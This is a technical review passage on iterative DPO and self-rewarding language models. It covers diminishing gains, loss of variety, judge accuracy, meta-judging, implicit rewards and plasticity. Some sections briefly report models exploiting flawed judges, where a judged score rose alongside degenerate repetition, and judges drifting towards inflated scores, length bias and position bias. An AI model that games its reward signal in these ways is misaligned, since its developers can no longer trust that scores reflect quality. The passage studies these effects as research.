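The formula supports part of this explanation. When two answers have little in common, a small change in the weights can drive their log-ratios apart. Once the log-ratios differ by 50, a β of 0.1 gives a σ factor of 0.007, and the pair has almost no further influence. But a gap in raw log-probability can't weaken the first update of a round, because the σ factor is then 0.5 whatever the gap.

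### Running out of useful problems

When solutions are checked against known answers, a problem yields a preference pair only if the samples include both a correct and an incorrect solution. If the model solves the problem with probability p, then n samples include both with probability 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 samples, this is almost certain when p is 0.5, but only 26% likely when p is 0.99 or 0.01, and 3% likely when p is 0.001. Training raises p towards 1 on the problems that the model can learn, so they stop yielding pairs. For most of the problems left unsolved, the model rarely writes a correct solution to learn from.

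Pang and colleagues guarded against both difficulties. They added the human-written solution to the correct ones for each problem. In the last two rounds they also raised the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, from 0.8 to 1.3 so that the model would still make mistakes. These measures kept the supply at 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. The gains shrank anyway, so a shortage of pairs can't explain the decline in this chain. But the pairs may have become less useful, because mistakes that the model makes only at a high temperature are rare in normal use.

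The proof-rewriting pipeline depended less on failures because it could also pair two valid proofs and prefer the one that improved more on the original, but its later rounds still regressed. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned the most common and productive rewrites, which left narrower and noisier examples to train on.

In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2025) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four tasks, using supervised fine-tuning followed by up to four rounds of DPO. The best DPO checkpoints beat the fine-tuned models by 4.6 to 9.2 points on GSM8K, but by no more than 1.4 points on the harder MATH problems. DPO worked better than further supervised fine-tuning when more than half of the initial model's samples were correct, and worse when fewer were.

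### Higher accuracy, less variety

Wu and colleagues are better known for finding that other abilities decline as accuracy rises over the rounds, which they call "self-improvement reversal". They examined this in detail in one of the three models, Mistral 7B, using three kinds of measurement.

One study examined the problems that a later checkpoint solved and the fine-tuned model missed when each gave its single most likely answer. Given up to 64 attempts at each problem, the fine-tuned model solved nearly all of them at least once. The study concluded that the later rounds had mostly made the model better at selecting answers it could already produce, and had hardly taught it to solve new problems.

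Near-perfect success on CommonsenseQA, one of the four test sets, is very weak evidence. Its questions are multiple-choice with five options, so someone guessing at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 64 attempts. The result is stronger evidence on GSM8K and the programming problems, where lucky guesses are much rarer.

Wu and colleagues then measured how much 50 answers to the same problem differed in wording, in meaning and, for GSM8K, in the equations they used. All three kinds of variety fell over the rounds, among both correct and incorrect answers.

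Finally, they trained on GSM8K and tested on algebra problems from MATH, which have five levels of difficulty. Iterative DPO raised overall accuracy but also widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels. Wu and colleagues interpret this as progress on simple problems at the expense of complex ones. Their measure, the gap divided by accuracy on the easiest level, can't establish that, because it can worsen even when the model improves on both. For example, if accuracy rose from 40% to 50% on the easiest problems and from 10% to 11% on the hardest, the measure would worsen from 0.75 to 0.78.

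Later results mostly fit the claim about selection. Tu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with one round of DPO using known answers, and its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 64.2% to 74.2%. But the share of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts barely changed, from 87.8% to 87.6%. This share also stayed nearly flat on two of the other three test sets, but rose from 35.3% to 41.2% on Minerva-Math.

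In the three-round chain, too, single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 rose between the first and third rounds, from 71.8% to 75.0%, while the accuracy of a majority vote among 256 answers fell from 82.2% to 81.4%. The original model's majority vote was already 79.2% accurate, higher than any later checkpoint's single-answer accuracy.

The proof-rewriting results are an exception. Before training, the best of 16 attempts added an average of 0.007 sub-proofs per theorem, and after three rounds it added 0.143. The trained checkpoints also beat the untrained model at nearly every number of attempts up to 16. Training therefore did more than raise the model's usual answer to the level of its previous best of 16, though the untrained model might have caught up if given hundreds of attempts.

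If most of a chain's gains come from selection, they are limited by what the original model could already do with enough attempts. Each round makes rare successes common, so the next round has fewer rare successes to select. A loss of variety also makes fresh samples less likely to contain a new approach.

### When the judge is wrong

Random labelling errors slow a chain down. At the start of a round every pair has the same σ factor, so a mislabelled pair cancels a correctly labelled one of the same kind. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the net push is 40% (70 − 30) of what perfect labels would give. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the model's answers with the human-written ones, which were always labelled as preferred in training. In each round it rated about 30% of the model's answers as equal or better. That figure includes ties, so the share of wrong labels is probably lower.

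Consistent errors can do more harm, because successive rounds build on them. The activation study shows signs of this. Qwen3-32B's grades made up 70% of the training reward, and it also graded the final test. As the test score of the first model in the table rose from 0.389 to 0.624, the share of highly repetitive outputs (those in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats) rose from 1.5% to 36.6%. One reconstruction of a patient summary included the phrase "symptoms consistent with symptoms of". Repetition grew even though Zhao and colleagues had never allowed a highly repetitive output to be the preferred response in a pair.

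The improvement wasn't just an artefact of the judge, though. Zhao and colleagues tested a model based on Llama 3.1 8B on texts unlike its training data. GPT-4.1-mini graded how well the model conveyed the intent behind harmful requests, and the score rose from 0.64 before DPO to 0.77 after four rounds. On patient summaries, however, a fixed rule checked whether the patient's sex was correct, and accuracy fell from 96% to 70%, the same as guessing without any reconstruction. The training rewards rarely depended on such details, and over the four rounds the model stopped preserving them.

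### Remedies and their measured effects

The largest measured effect comes from changing the loss. Pang and colleagues added a term that directly raises the probability of the preferred response:

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \ell \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here |y_w| is the length of the preferred response and α sets the strength of the new term (1 in these experiments). Without the new term, the first round reached 61.8% instead of 73.1%, and even the correct solutions became less probable as training went on. Because the term involves only the preferred response, a similar rejected response can't cancel it. All four rounds in the table included this term, but the gains still shrank.

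Supplying new problems doesn't always keep the gains from shrinking. Xiong and colleagues used new prompts in every round, but their moving-reference chain gained 4.0 points on GSM8K in the first round and only 2.4 in the second and third combined. Tu and colleagues compared their six-round chain, which had 8,000 problems, with another team's iterative DPO run, which started from the same model and had 200,000. Their chain finished at 48.2% and the larger run at 47.0%. The two runs also differed in other ways, so this shows only that more problems don't guarantee a better result.

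Tu and colleagues think their own chain did better because they raised the sampling temperature, from 0.7 in the first three rounds to 1.0 in the next two and 1.2 in the last. They raised it because scores had nearly stopped rising after the third round, and they report further gains afterwards. Without a parallel run at a constant temperature, we can't tell how much of the later gain was due to the higher temperature.

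Replay mixes pairs from earlier rounds with new ones, so that a model whose outputs are becoming less varied doesn't train only on its latest ones. Ahuja and colleagues present it as a way to prevent collapse and allow steady improvement over many rounds. Their chains used replay throughout and still declined after the second or third round, though replay may have delayed the decline.

Yang and colleagues added noise to the reference policy's predictions for the rejected response, and trained the noise to make the two responses harder to tell apart. If the noise lowers the reference log-probability of the rejected response by 10, that response begins the round with a log-ratio of +10. With β at 0.1, the σ factor is then 0.731 instead of 0.5, so the first update is stronger. They also used a stronger model to decide whether the human or the generated answer was better. With both changes, GPT-4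 compared the new method's answers with the baseline's, and the new method's win rate was 29.4 percentage points higher than its loss rate. This result doesn't separate the effect of the noise from that of the better labels.

Another option is to use a separate preference model as the judge. Tu and colleagues compared several judges over a single round, starting from the same Qwen2.5-7B model, which scored 56.7%. Training with known answers as the judge raised the score to 63.0%, compared with 62.2% for a reward model that graded whole solutions and 62.8% for one that graded each step. The best result was 64.0%, which came from the step-grading model after they added pairs in which the rejected solution had a high grade but a wrong final answer. These pairs are meant to stop the model from exploiting the judge's mistakes. Differences of about one point could be due to chance. The starting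 model mattered far more, since with known answers as the judge, Llama 3.1 8B gained only 0.3 points while Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.3.

### What a flattening curve leaves open

Gains can shrink over successive rounds even as parts of the training process improve. In the three-round chain of Tu and colleagues, the retrained reward model got better at finding wrong steps in every round, while the model's gains on three of the four test sets kept shrinking. Ahuja and colleagues chose new training settings for each round, but their model still got worse in the fourth. Other parts of the process can get worse at the same time. For example, the responses the model writes for training can become less varied.

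Pang and colleagues' shrinking gains could therefore have come from a process that improved, got worse or never changed. To find out which, one could run the fourth-round process, with its samples and settings, on the original Llama 2 model with the same budget, and compare the gain with the first round's 17.5 points.

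## When the model's own judgement is trained along with it

When the model labels its own pairs, each round of training also changes the judge, whereas known answers and fixed reward models provide the same standard every round. This is the most direct way preference training could improve its own process. A better judge mislabels fewer pairs, so the next round learns from cleaner data, and the resulting model may judge better still. If errors are random, each wrong label cancels a correct one on average, so raising the judge's accuracy from 80% to 90% raises the net training signal from 60% to 80% of what perfect labels would give.

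### A model that grades its own answers

To teach their self-rewarding model to grade, Yuan and colleagues used a public dataset in which people had ranked several human-written responses to the same prompt. A fine-tuned Llama 2 wrote a short justification and a score for each response. The researchers kept the evaluations whose scores matched the human ranking, which gave them 1,630 grading examples. Supervised fine-tuning on these and 3,200 human-written answers produced the first checkpoint, M1, and two DPO rounds then produced M2 and M3.

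| Checkpoint | Judge of its training pairs | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on answers only | – | – | 65.1% | – |
| M1 | – | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M2 | M1 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M3 | M2 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model got better at grading answers as well as writing them, although the DPO pairs contained few examples of grading, if any. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions in general also gets better at following grading instructions.

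Most of the improvement in judging came before the DPO rounds began. The model's agreement with people rose by 13.6 points when the researchers added the grading examples, which carried information from human rankings, and by 3.0 points over the two DPO rounds. The wording of the grading prompt mattered even more. With a different prompt, the model fine-tuned on answers alone agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs.

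M3 also never labelled any training data. Only M1 and M2 did, and their judging accuracy differed by 1.7 points. If errors are random, that difference would strengthen the net push towards better responses by about 6%. The second round used 75% more pairs than the first but raised the win rate by 5.1 points, compared with 5.4 in the first, so the win rates don't show that the better judge made training more productive. The judging test used only about 190 prompts, so part of the 1.7 points may be chance. It also used responses written by people, whereas in training the judge ranked the model's own.

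The win rates also need some caution, because GPT-4 judged the answers and language-model judges tend to favour long ones. The researchers compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and also found that later checkpoints had a larger advantage over the fine-tuned baseline.

### Training the judging skill directly

In the self-rewarding chain, better judging was a by-product. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a chain that also trains the judging. It started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the model had to evaluate its own evaluations. Each round went as follows:

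1. The model wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every response 11 times.
2. The researchers averaged the grades and formed pairs of responses. Among responses with similarly high grades they preferred the shortest, and among those with similarly low grades they rejected the longest, to counter the judge's bias towards length.
3. For each prompt, they took the response whose grades varied most. The model compared the written judgements of that response two at a time, in both orders, and chose the more accurate one. In this role it is called the meta-judge.
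4. The researchers turned the wins and losses into ratings, as in chess, and paired the highest-rated judgement with the lowest-rated one.
5. They ran DPO on the response pairs and the judgement pairs together.

The third and fourth rounds used only response pairs. For comparison, the researchers ran a self-rewarding chain from the same starting model, with the same length rule but no judgement pairs.

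| Round | Win rate, no judge training | Win rate, judge training | Agreement with GPT-4, no judge training | Agreement with GPT-4, judge training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.47% | 25.47% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% | 55.2% | 60.1% |
| 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% | 54.9% | 61.6% |
| 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

The win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge and a correction for length. Each checkpoint picked the best and worst of seven responses from the original Llama model, and agreement is how often GPT-4 also preferred the one picked as best to the one picked as worst. Ties count as half, so guessing would score 50%.

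The chain with judge training finished 4 points ahead. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, it scored 29.1% to the other's 27.3%, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each score.

It is less clear that better judging was the reason. The judge in each round is the checkpoint from the round before. In the third round, judge agreement was 61.6% in the chain with judge training and 54.9% in the other, the largest difference in the table. Yet the chain with the weaker judge gained more, 4.5 points against 2.8. In the fourth round, the judges were only 2.3 points apart, but the chain with judge training gained 4.0 points and the other gained 0.6. The two chains had different checkpoints by then, so this isn't a clean comparison of judges. Training on judgement pairs also updates the weights that write the answers, so it might improve the answers directly.

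Judge training also pushed scores upwards. When the meta-judge compared two judgements with different scores in the first round, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time. Training on those choices made the judge more likely to give high scores. In the second round, the meta-judge chose the higher score 98% of the time, so the judge was learning little except to score higher. The judge's average score for a fixed set of prompts rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The meta-judge also became biased towards whichever judgement came first. When two judgements gave the same score, it chose the first one 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second.

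Raising every grade by the same amount wouldn't change the pairs, because only the order of the grades matters. But the scale stops at 5, so rising grades bunch together at the top and it becomes harder to tell good responses from very good ones. The researchers report this problem, and say that the bias towards the first judgement hindered further improvement in the third round. Agreement with human rankings rose early in the chain, but the improvement didn't last.

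*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) later reported that the preferred and rejected responses in self-rewarding chains grow more alike as the model improves, until the two halves of the DPO gradient cancel. Its remedy takes rejected responses from the original model and preferred ones from a temporary "future" model trained one step ahead. This keeps the two responses distinct, but Roe and colleagues found that pairs contrasting a new model with an old one can also strengthen traits unrelated to quality.

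*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of a solution, because earlier methods did poorly in mathematics. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains a model's different internal judges to agree with each other. This removes contradictions between labels, but the judges can still agree on a wrong label.

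### The judge inside a DPO model

One of those internal judges needs no grading prompt. DPO's derivation expresses the reward for a response as β times its log-ratio, so a model trained with DPO can score any response by how much more probable training has made it. This score is called the implicit reward. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, used it to label the pairs for further rounds, in a method called DICE. The reward in round t is

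$$r_t(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)\big]-\alpha\,|y|$$

where π_{t−1} is the latest checkpoint, π_{t−2} is the one before it, |y| is the length of the response in characters and α sets the penalty for length. The model writes 16 responses per prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones form a pair. In the best runs, half of the training pairs came from the original preference dataset.

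Without the length penalty, this judge would stay the same from round to round in the ideal case. Suppose the last round reached the best solution for some reward r. Then β times the log-ratio equals r, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, so each later round in an ideal chain would reuse the same reward. Fresh responses could still help in practice, because the implicit reward can score answers that were not in the original dataset.

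DICE raised the length-controlled win rate of a Llama 3 8B model from 18.2% to 25.1% in one round and 27.6% in two. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 12.7% to 19.0% and then 20.7%. Much of the gain came from the length penalty. Chen and colleagues set its strength so that preferred and rejected responses had about the same average length, which cut the difference from 1,031 characters to 21. When Zephyr trained only on its own pairs, one round reached 18.9% with the penalty and 13.3% without it, so an engineer's correction to the judge contributed more than the uncorrected judge did. Training beyond three iterations brought no continued improvement.

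### Retraining a separate judge

Tu and colleagues used a separate reward model as the judge and retrained it between rounds. After each round, the new model solved the training problems, and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, marked the steps of its solutions as right or wrong. The researchers used about 7,500 such queries per round to update the reward model, which then selected the next preference pairs. By the third round, the reward model was better at finding wrong steps than one published competitor and slightly worse than another that Qwen's developers had trained on a large private dataset.

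This judge clearly improved, but it learned from a stronger model's labels. Such a chain can keep improving as long as it can still learn from the outside model, but this is different from a model becoming a better judge through its own training.

Evidence conflicts on whether a separate judge is more accurate than the implicit reward. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained a "golden" reward model to stand in for human preferences and used it to relabel a public dataset. They then trained two kinds of judge from the same small Pythia checkpoints on the same labels. The explicit judge had an added layer that gives each response a single score, and the implicit judge was an ordinary DPO model. The explicit judge was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 responses in every setting. It also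 produced the better model when they used each judge's estimated preference probabilities to train a new one.

The reason may be that the implicit judge is too flexible. It sums a log-ratio for every token, and each log-ratio depends on an output layer that covers the whole vocabulary. When the researchers flipped preference labels at random, the implicit judge could memorise them, while the explicit judge did no better than chance. A judge that can memorise noise is more likely to learn accidental patterns in its training data.

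Chen and colleagues had found the reverse. On 500 pairs of responses from Zephyr, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time, and an explicit reward model trained on the same data only 62.4%. But those pairs came from DICE's own training data. The implicit reward, with its length penalty, had already selected them as the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, so they were the pairs on which its scores differed most. Zhang and colleagues' test may favour the explicit reward model, because their golden model also gives each response a single score. Their result is better controlled, but it comes from models with at most 2.8 billion parameters.

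### When a model can learn from its own verdicts

A self-judging model can improve only if its verdicts separate its better responses from its worse ones. Song and colleagues measure this with the generation-verification gap. For a model f and a judge g,

$$\text{gap}(f,g)=J(f_g)-J(f)$$

where J(f) is the average quality of the model's responses and J(f_g) is their average quality after the judge has filtered or reweighted them. In a self-judging chain, f and g are the same model. If training reproduces the filtered responses with an error of at most ε, then the next model improves by at least gap(f, g) − ε.

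The accuracy of a model's verdicts doesn't alone determine the gap. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and approves every answer it writes. Its verdicts are 90% accurate, but filtering removes nothing, so the gap is zero.

The gap also tends to close over successive rounds. Suppose that 50 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and that it approves 40 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones. Of the 55 approved answers, 73% are correct, compared with 50% of all its answers, so the gap is 23 points. An ideal round would produce a model that writes only the kinds of answers that were approved. If that model judges in the same way, it approves everything. The gap is then zero, although 27% of its answers still contain mistakes that it can't detect.

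Song and colleagues measured gaps in several model families, sampling 128 responses per problem. With nearly every method of judging, the smallest models and Llama 2 7B had no positive gap in mathematics, even though they solved some of the problems. With some methods, the relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room left for it, grew steadily with pre-training compute. When one model judged another's answers, the gap grew with the judge's ability and shrank with the ability of the model that wrote the answers. When self-improvement was repeated, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, at a rate that didn't depend on the model's capacity. The variety of responses also fell.

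As the model's answers get better, their remaining mistakes become harder to find, so the judge has to improve just to keep the gains constant from one round to the next. Yuan and colleagues tested every checkpoint on the same human-written responses, so the rise from 78.7% to 81.7% doesn't show whether judging improved as fast as the task got harder.

### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) offers another account of what self-judging does. It defines "sharpening" as any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward, which measures the model's own certainty. On this account, a model may have hidden knowledge, in that its certainty may be a good guide to quality but finding the responses it is most certain of takes a lot of computation. Training can do that computation in advance, so that the model gives such responses straight away.

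In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the self-reward is the log-probability that the current model gives to a response. We can put this into the formula for an ideal round, with the last checkpoint as the reference policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta}\;=\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With β at 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the first with probability 0.60. Over three rounds, the odds of that answer rise from 1.5 to 2.25, 5.06 and 25.6, so its probability rises to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96. The log-odds double each round, whereas a fixed reward would raise them by the same amount each time.

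The judge becomes more decisive every round, which can look like improvement, but its ranking of the answers never changes. If the first answer is correct, accuracy on this question approaches 100%, and if the second is correct, accuracy approaches zero. Over many questions, accuracy approaches the share on which the answer the original model preferred was right. A judge that follows written criteria can do better, because it may detect a mistake in an answer that the model considers likely. It is still limited by the model's ability to recognise mistakes, unless training or outside information improves that ability.

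### Does a better judge produce a better model?

Large differences between judges matter. Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO with a fixed explicit judge, varying only the share of wrong labels in the judge's training data. Without added errors, the final model beat the starting model in 84% of comparisons. With 30% of labels flipped, it won 67%. With 45% flipped, it won 17%, so training had made it much worse, and its win rate fell from round to round. The labels were flipped at random, but a reward model trained on them makes consistent errors, which can build up over the rounds.

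These judges differed far more than successive judges in a self-rewarding chain do. A judge's size and training data are also poor guides to its usefulness. In the first round of the meta-rewarding experiment, the researchers tried replacing the 8-billion-parameter model's own grades with those of a 34-billion-parameter outside reward model. The win rate was 24.6%, slightly lower than before training, compared with 27.9% when the model used its own grades. The researchers suspect that the outside judge favoured long answers.

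A more direct test compares a chain whose judge changes with one whose judge stays frozen. Yuan and colleagues and Tu and colleagues include no such comparison in their main results, so their rising judging scores don't show how much the judge contributed to the model's progress. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), on models for chemistry, keeps its judge frozen so that changes in the judge can't explain a gain, and because a changing reward can make training unstable.

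Updating the judge has generally worked better than keeping it fixed in studies that compared the two. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes robot experiments in which periodic updates beat a frozen judge, though each comparison used a single training run and the two methods used unequal resources. It also covers VeriFine, a system for reasoning about driving. When the model stops improving, an AI agent revises the judge's grading criteria and asks human experts to settle disagreements. The judge's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.55 to 0.85, and the model's reasoning score rose from 68.1 to 83.1 with matched training budgets. This is good evidence that a better judge can help a stalled model improve again, but human experts helped improve the judge.

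*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) removes the outside labels. A Challenger model writes difficult tasks, a Solver model answers them, and an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters judges the answers. To avoid training the judge on its own verdicts, the researchers use pairs in which one response should be better because of how the models produced it. In some pairs, the Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's, since only the Solver has been trained to answer well. In others, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks ranks above one the Solver wrote in a single attempt. This second kind of pair can expose the judge to better answers than the Solver usually gives.

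Chu and colleagues report better overall results with this updated judge than with a frozen one. Their full method also kept improving for at least ten iterations, while two earlier methods got worse after two, but those methods differed in more than the judge. The experiments used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, and the judge had already been trained on preference data before the chain began. The comparison with a frozen judge supports updating the judge throughout a chain, but it doesn't show whether the tenth judge would train the original Solver better than the first did, because the tenth had adapted to the answers of a much later Solver.

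## Whether a trained checkpoint is easier or harder to train again

Each round also changes the model that the next round starts from, so the same recipe might produce a larger or smaller gain on the new checkpoint than it would have on the old one. There is evidence for both. Very long training on a narrow set of examples can leave a model that learns little from later training, while a single DPO run can prepare a model well for further training.

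Most of this evidence concerns a later stage of reinforcement learning (RL), not another round of DPO. In this kind of RL, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This resembles DPO with fresh samples, except that the model keeps writing new answers throughout the run, so the results may apply only partly to DPO chains.

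### Ways to measure trainability

There are at least three measures of trainability: the gain after a fixed amount of training, the amount of training needed to reach a chosen score, and the final score. They can rank the same checkpoints differently.

Suppose the same procedure raises one model's accuracy from 40% to 60% and another's from 80% to 92%. The first model gains more percentage points (20 against 12), but the second gains more in log-odds (about 1.06 against 0.81) and eliminates a larger share of its errors (60% against a third). An ideal round adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the model starts, which is a reason to prefer that scale, but neither scale is neutral on a benchmark that mixes easy problems with impossible ones. The second model also has the higher final accuracy, which matters most to a developer choosing a starting point, but that may be entirely because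 it started higher.

*No Second Run* (2026), a report on training a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch, combines the starting score and the rate of learning in a measure it calls learning aptitude. The researchers fine-tune a model on examples from one subject, test it at intervals, and fit a line to the scores:

$$s(N)=b+k\,\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0}$$

N is the amount of training data so far, N₀ is the amount at the first test, b is the fitted score at N₀, and k is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in data. The data needed to reach a target score s* is N₀ · 10^((s* − b)/k).

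For example, suppose checkpoint A has b = 50 and k = 10, and checkpoint B has b = 56 and k = 4. To reach a score of 58, A needs 6.3 times N₀ and B needs 3.2 times. To reach 62, A needs 15.8 times N₀ and B needs 31.6 times. B is easier to train to scores below 60, and A is easier to train to scores above 60.

The same report shows that a checkpoint's current score can be a poor guide to its score after more training. The researchers gave 23 pre-training checkpoints a small, standard course of supervised fine-tuning. Among 13 checkpoints from early in the run, the rankings before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean identical rankings), but among 10 later ones it was only 0.44. Between steps 123,000 and 210,000, the score before fine-tuning stayed near 61 while the score after fine-tuning rose from 65.3 to 66.8, so someone watching only the score before fine-tuning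 might have stopped the run too early.

The researchers did not repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds, so small differences in rank may be due to chance. They also used different benchmarks before and after fine-tuning, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't give a gain. They used learning aptitude only to compare different models, and left comparing checkpoints within one run to future work. Still, the method would suit a DPO chain. One could train each checkpoint on the same preference pairs, in several amounts, and compare the fitted lines.

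Each checkpoint normally generates its own preference pairs. A later round may therefore gain less because its pairs have become less informative, even if the weights are as easy to change as before. Training the checkpoints on the same pairs removes that difference, although those pairs may suit one checkpoint better than another.

### Too much training on too little

Plasticity is a network's capacity to keep learning. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how plasticity declines when supervised fine-tuning goes on too long. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, kept one checkpoint after 2 passes through the data and another after 32, and then trained both with RL.

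| | 2 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the fine-tuning data | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| Extra problems solved with several attempts | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Token entropy | 0.184 | 0.024 |

The 32-pass checkpoint was slightly more accurate before RL but gained much less from it, both on problems like those in its training and on other tasks.

Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If a model were choosing between two tokens, an entropy of 0.184 would mean the likelier one had a probability of about 95.5%, and 0.024 would mean about 99.6%. An over-confident model rarely samples other tokens, so RL has few alternatives to compare. In the two-token case, RL's average update to the gap between the tokens' log-probabilities is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the likelier token's probability.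 This is less than a tenth as large at 99.6% as at 95.5%.

The 32-pass model had larger gradients during RL, so over-confidence can't be the whole explanation. Its weights still moved less and its reward improved less. Liu, Liu and colleagues attribute this to a sharp parameter landscape, in which a small change in the weights has a large effect on the loss. Successive updates may then point in different directions and partly cancel. The long fine-tuning had also pushed a small share of the weights very far from their original values, and RL hardly moved them back.

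Their repair, called Rejuvenation, first averages the over-trained weights with those of the original model, which halves every change if the two are weighted equally. It then finds the tokens where fine-tuning had most reduced the model's uncertainty, identifies the neurons that contribute most to those confident predictions, and resets those neurons to their original values. The repaired models gained more from RL, and on unfamiliar tasks they did better than models whose fine-tuning had stopped at a moderate point. At least some of the lost plasticity was therefore recoverable.

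This study didn't use preference optimisation, and its 32 passes are far more than a typical DPO round, which often makes only one. A long chain of DPO rounds might still do similar damage gradually. Wu and colleagues found that answers become less varied over DPO rounds, which is consistent with this possibility, but reduced variety alone doesn't establish that a model has become harder to train.

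### Primacy bias in DPO

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence on DPO in *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*. They tested for primacy bias, a term from earlier RL work for overfitting to early experience in a way that harms later learning. They trained two copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on mathematics data. One copy trained normally, with a single update per batch. The other received 200 updates on one small batch, then trained normally on the rest. Even after training on all the data, the second copy's mathematics performance had not recovered.

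This shows that DPO can do lasting harm when a model trains too hard on its first few pairs. It is weaker evidence that the model had become slower to learn. The second copy was already damaged when normal training began, so it might have learned at the usual rate but started from a worse point. The researchers also chose an extreme case, two hundred updates on one batch, to make any effect visible.

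Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that the harm could compound in a chain, because an overfitted model writes poorer responses, and the next round then learns from those. They propose a method that uses each batch of prompts several times, with new responses each time. Before every update the method moves the weights part of the way back to the original model:

$$\theta \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{init}}$$

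where θ stands for the current weights, θ_init for the original ones, and α for the share of the accumulated change that survives. The method also mixes original data with the model's own responses, and adds a supervised loss that directly raises the probability of preferred responses. The researchers report that it improved several preference-optimisation methods, including iterative DPO. Because it alters the weights, the data and the loss together, the overall improvement doesn't show how much the partial resets contributed.

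Partial resets also limit how far a chain of updates can move the weights. Suppose every update moves them by d in the same direction. Without resets, ten updates move them 10d. If each reset keeps half of the accumulated change (α = 0.5), the total approaches 2d, and with α = 0.9 it approaches 10d. Resets may therefore preserve plasticity but lose some of the accumulation that makes a chain useful. Complete restarts had a similar effect in Roe and colleagues' experiments, where traits mostly stopped growing.

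### DPO as preparation for reinforcement learning

Many developers run DPO between supervised fine-tuning and RL. Running the same RL with and without the DPO stage tests whether DPO makes a model a better starting point.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, compares RL from a supervised checkpoint with RL from a DPO checkpoint for a 7-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the preferred responses in the DPO pairs and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected responses, so none came from the model being trained. The researchers then ran 1,000 steps of RL from each checkpoint. The table gives four individual results and the average over ten benchmarks.

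| Benchmark | Supervised checkpoint, before and after RL | Gain | DPO checkpoint, before and after RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 70.1 → 71.9 | 1.8 | 72.7 → 74.1 | 1.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 → 62.4 | 4.8 | 62.7 → 64.2 | 1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 → 70.7 | 2.9 | 75.1 → 73.4 | −1.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 84.1 → 83.2 | −0.9 | 83.7 → 86.8 | 3.1 |
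| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 74.9 → 77.4 | 2.5 | 74.8 → 77.9 | 3.1 |

The DPO checkpoint was ahead by an average of 2.6 points before RL and 2.2 points after it. The report calls it the better starting point, which is correct by final score. But it gained less from RL than the other checkpoint, 1.4 points against 1.8, and converting the averages to log-odds doesn't reverse that order.

The individual results are more mixed. On programming, DPO had added 7.3 points, and RL then removed some of them. On BBH and MMLU, the two checkpoints started within half a point of each other, so their gains are easier to compare. The DPO checkpoint gained more, which hints that DPO made the model easier to train in some respects. However, the comparison used one run from each checkpoint, and differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

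The DPO checkpoint also had lower entropy than the supervised one, which by the account above should have made it harder to train. But it solved more AIME problems when given up to 32 attempts, so a model can become more confident and still reach more correct answers. RL tends to make a model routinely give answers it used to reach only occasionally, so success over many attempts may be a better sign of readiness for more training than entropy is.

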